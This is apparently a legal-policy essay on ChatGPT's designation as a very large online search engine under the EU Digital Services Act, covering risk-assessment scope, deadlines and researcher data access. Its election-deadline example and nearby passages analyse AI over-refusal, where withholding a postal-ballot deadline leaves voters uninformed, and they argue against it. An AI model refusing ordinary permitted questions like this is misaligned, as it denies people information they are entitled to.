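When the Commission chose the first designated services in April 2023, one of its officials thought a future AI law was more likely than the DSA to cover ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that web search is now a full part of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI has treated it as a search engine in its DSA reports since 2024.

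OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). This is three and a half times the DSA's threshold and a third more than the 120.4 million it reported in October 2025. For comparison, PPC Land gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. The companies supply these figures themselves. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI confirmed that its count includes only people who use ChatGPT to search, so ChatGPT's total number of users is higher.

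The legal dispute is about what kind of service ChatGPT is. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the DSA's definition of a search engine as an intermediary that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and "returns results in any format". ChatGPT meets most of this definition when it looks something up, because it takes a user's question, searches the web, and returns the results as written text.

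ChatGPT is hard to call an "intermediary" because it writes its own text rather than passing on what others have published. Mast points out that ordinary search engines were already a special case in a law for services that carry other people's content, and that chatbots fit that law even less well. He still finds the designation defensible, since many people use ChatGPT as a search engine and the law does not require search engines to return a list of links.

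Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that the Commission should look at what the service does for people. It cited the decision against X, in which the Commission had taken a similar approach to the word "provider". Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this view. It describes a chatbot that searches all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and writes a single answer from both. That description is close to ChatGPT, although no court has yet ruled on the point.

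The recital calls a chatbot a search engine only "to the extent that" it searches. ChatGPT has to search to tell a user what a party announced this morning. If the user asks for the best arguments against a rent cap, the model may answer from its training alone, without acting as a search engine.

### Is ordinary chat a related system?

The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" in its announcement and claimed the power to examine the functions behind it and, "where applicable, any related system". It did not say whether ordinary chat counts as a related system. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from the design of its service and from related systems, so how many of ChatGPT's answers the assessment must cover depends on this classification.

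Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including chat. They also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messages, a precedent that could support excluding chat. Someone arguing for this narrow reading could add that the AI Act exists to deal with models, and that a designation based on search users should not extend to everything else a company offers.

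The comparison with Snapchat is not very convincing. Messages between friends on Snapchat do not pass through the public feed, but in ChatGPT the same model writes answers with and without search, often in the same conversation, and a change in its training affects both. A narrow reading that covered only answers using search would also give OpenAI an incentive to make the model search less often, since it would then have fewer answers to assess.

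If OpenAI responds to the broader reading with more refusals, it would limit speech in many more conversations. The broader reading would also oblige OpenAI to assess those refusals. The Commission may clarify the term in its decision on Grok, which raises almost the same question about a chatbot attached to a platform.

### When the duties begin and the public can read the results

The European Commission's notice on ChatGPT gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". In the press, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of November, and PPC Land gave it as the end of December. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, so PPC Land's date fits the notice and MLex's is a month too early. The exact day depends on when the Commission formally notified OpenAI.

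OpenAI must have its first risk assessment ready by then, but it might not publish the assessment until about April 2028, three months after the first audit is due.

By that time, the first assessment will describe an old product. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* expects the work to be harder for AI companies than ordinary platforms, because their models and features change so quickly and there is little guidance. OpenAI also has to cover its advertising, which reached European users in August 2026. It says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. But a company that sells space beside its answers has a commercial reason to avoid divisive political subjects, so an assessor should check whether answers on them changed when the advertisements arrived.

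A poor assessment would not lead to an immediate penalty. The shopping platform Temu was fined almost exactly two years after its designation, according to dates given by PPC Land. At the same pace, a first decision on ChatGPT would come in August 2028.

### One election question, six possible answers

Suppose that before a German federal election, 10,000 people ask ChatGPT when their postal ballots must arrive. The correct answer is by 6 p.m. on election day, and a postmark from that day is not enough.

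OpenAI would first identify the risks. A wrong deadline could harm the election, and withholding the right one would affect people's freedom to receive information. Both risks belong in a DSA assessment. A wrong deadline is a severe harm to the voter because her ballot can't be counted once the real deadline has passed. OpenAI would then compare possible measures with letting the model answer from memory. The numbers below are invented.

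| Measure | Assumption | Voters misled (safety gained) | Voters who learn the deadline (information lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 6% of answers are wrong | 600 | 9,400 |
| Refuse | Half find the deadline elsewhere | 0 (600 fewer) | 5,000 (4,400 fewer) |
| Give only a link to the election authority | 70% find the deadline there | 0 (600 fewer) | 7,000 (2,400 fewer) |
| Answer from memory with a general warning | A quarter of those misled check and find the deadline; 5% of the others give up | 450 (150 fewer) | 9,080 (320 fewer) |
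| Search and cite an official source | 2% of answers are wrong | 200 (400 fewer) | 9,800 (400 more) |
| Cite the source and add the authority's link | Half of those misled check and find the deadline | 100 (500 fewer) | 9,900 (500 more) |

A company that counted only misled voters would rate refusing to answer and giving only a link as equally good, and better than any other option. If it also counted the voters who learn the deadline, refusing would be clearly worse, because the link helps more people.

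The choice between a bare link and a sourced answer with a link is closer. The bare link protects 100 more voters from a wrong deadline but leaves 3,000 without an answer, so it is better only if misleading one voter is more than 30 times as bad as leaving one uninformed. If 30% of the sourced answers were wrong, 1,500 voters would be misled and that threshold would fall from 30 to 2. Many people would then prefer the link. OpenAI therefore needs its own recent error rates in each language before it can call any of these measures proportionate.

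A general warning works poorly because it makes people doubt right and wrong answers alike. A specific warning that mailed ballots must arrive by the deadline, whatever their postmark, would be much more useful.

The status of ordinary chat also matters in this example because, on the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess answers based on a web search but perhaps not answers given without one, which here mislead three times as many voters.

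If the same voters asked whether postal voting is open to fraud, the table would be less helpful. The model could cite a factual record, but there is no single correct answer, and a link to the election authority would give only the state's view of its own elections. An answer with sources still seems best, provided they include serious critics as well as officials. The model's choice of newspapers then becomes part of the risk to media pluralism. A refusal would prevent some misleading answers but also withhold evidence that could reassure a worried voter.

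### What researchers could obtain before 2028

Outsiders may not have to wait for OpenAI's report. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation gives researchers two ways to request data from OpenAI once the duties apply. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national authority can ask for internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's measures are adequate. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask for publicly accessible data from the service.

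Researchers will probably learn little about ChatGPT from public data because, unlike posts on X, most of its answers appear in private conversations. They can put their own questions to the chatbot, but they cannot find out this way what other people ask or how often the model refuses to answer them.

Vetted access could be far more useful. A researcher studying ChatGPT's answers about elections could request the dates when its standing instructions and filters changed, with refusal rates in each language before and after. She would need only totals, not anyone's conversations. These records could show whether a refusal began with a measure OpenAI adopted for its DSA assessment or with a new model it released everywhere.

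OpenAI could object that some of this is a trade secret, which the law also protects. The procedure has also started slowly. PPC Land reports that Germany's authority had received eight applications for data under Article 40 by the end of 2025, of which the applicants withdrew six.
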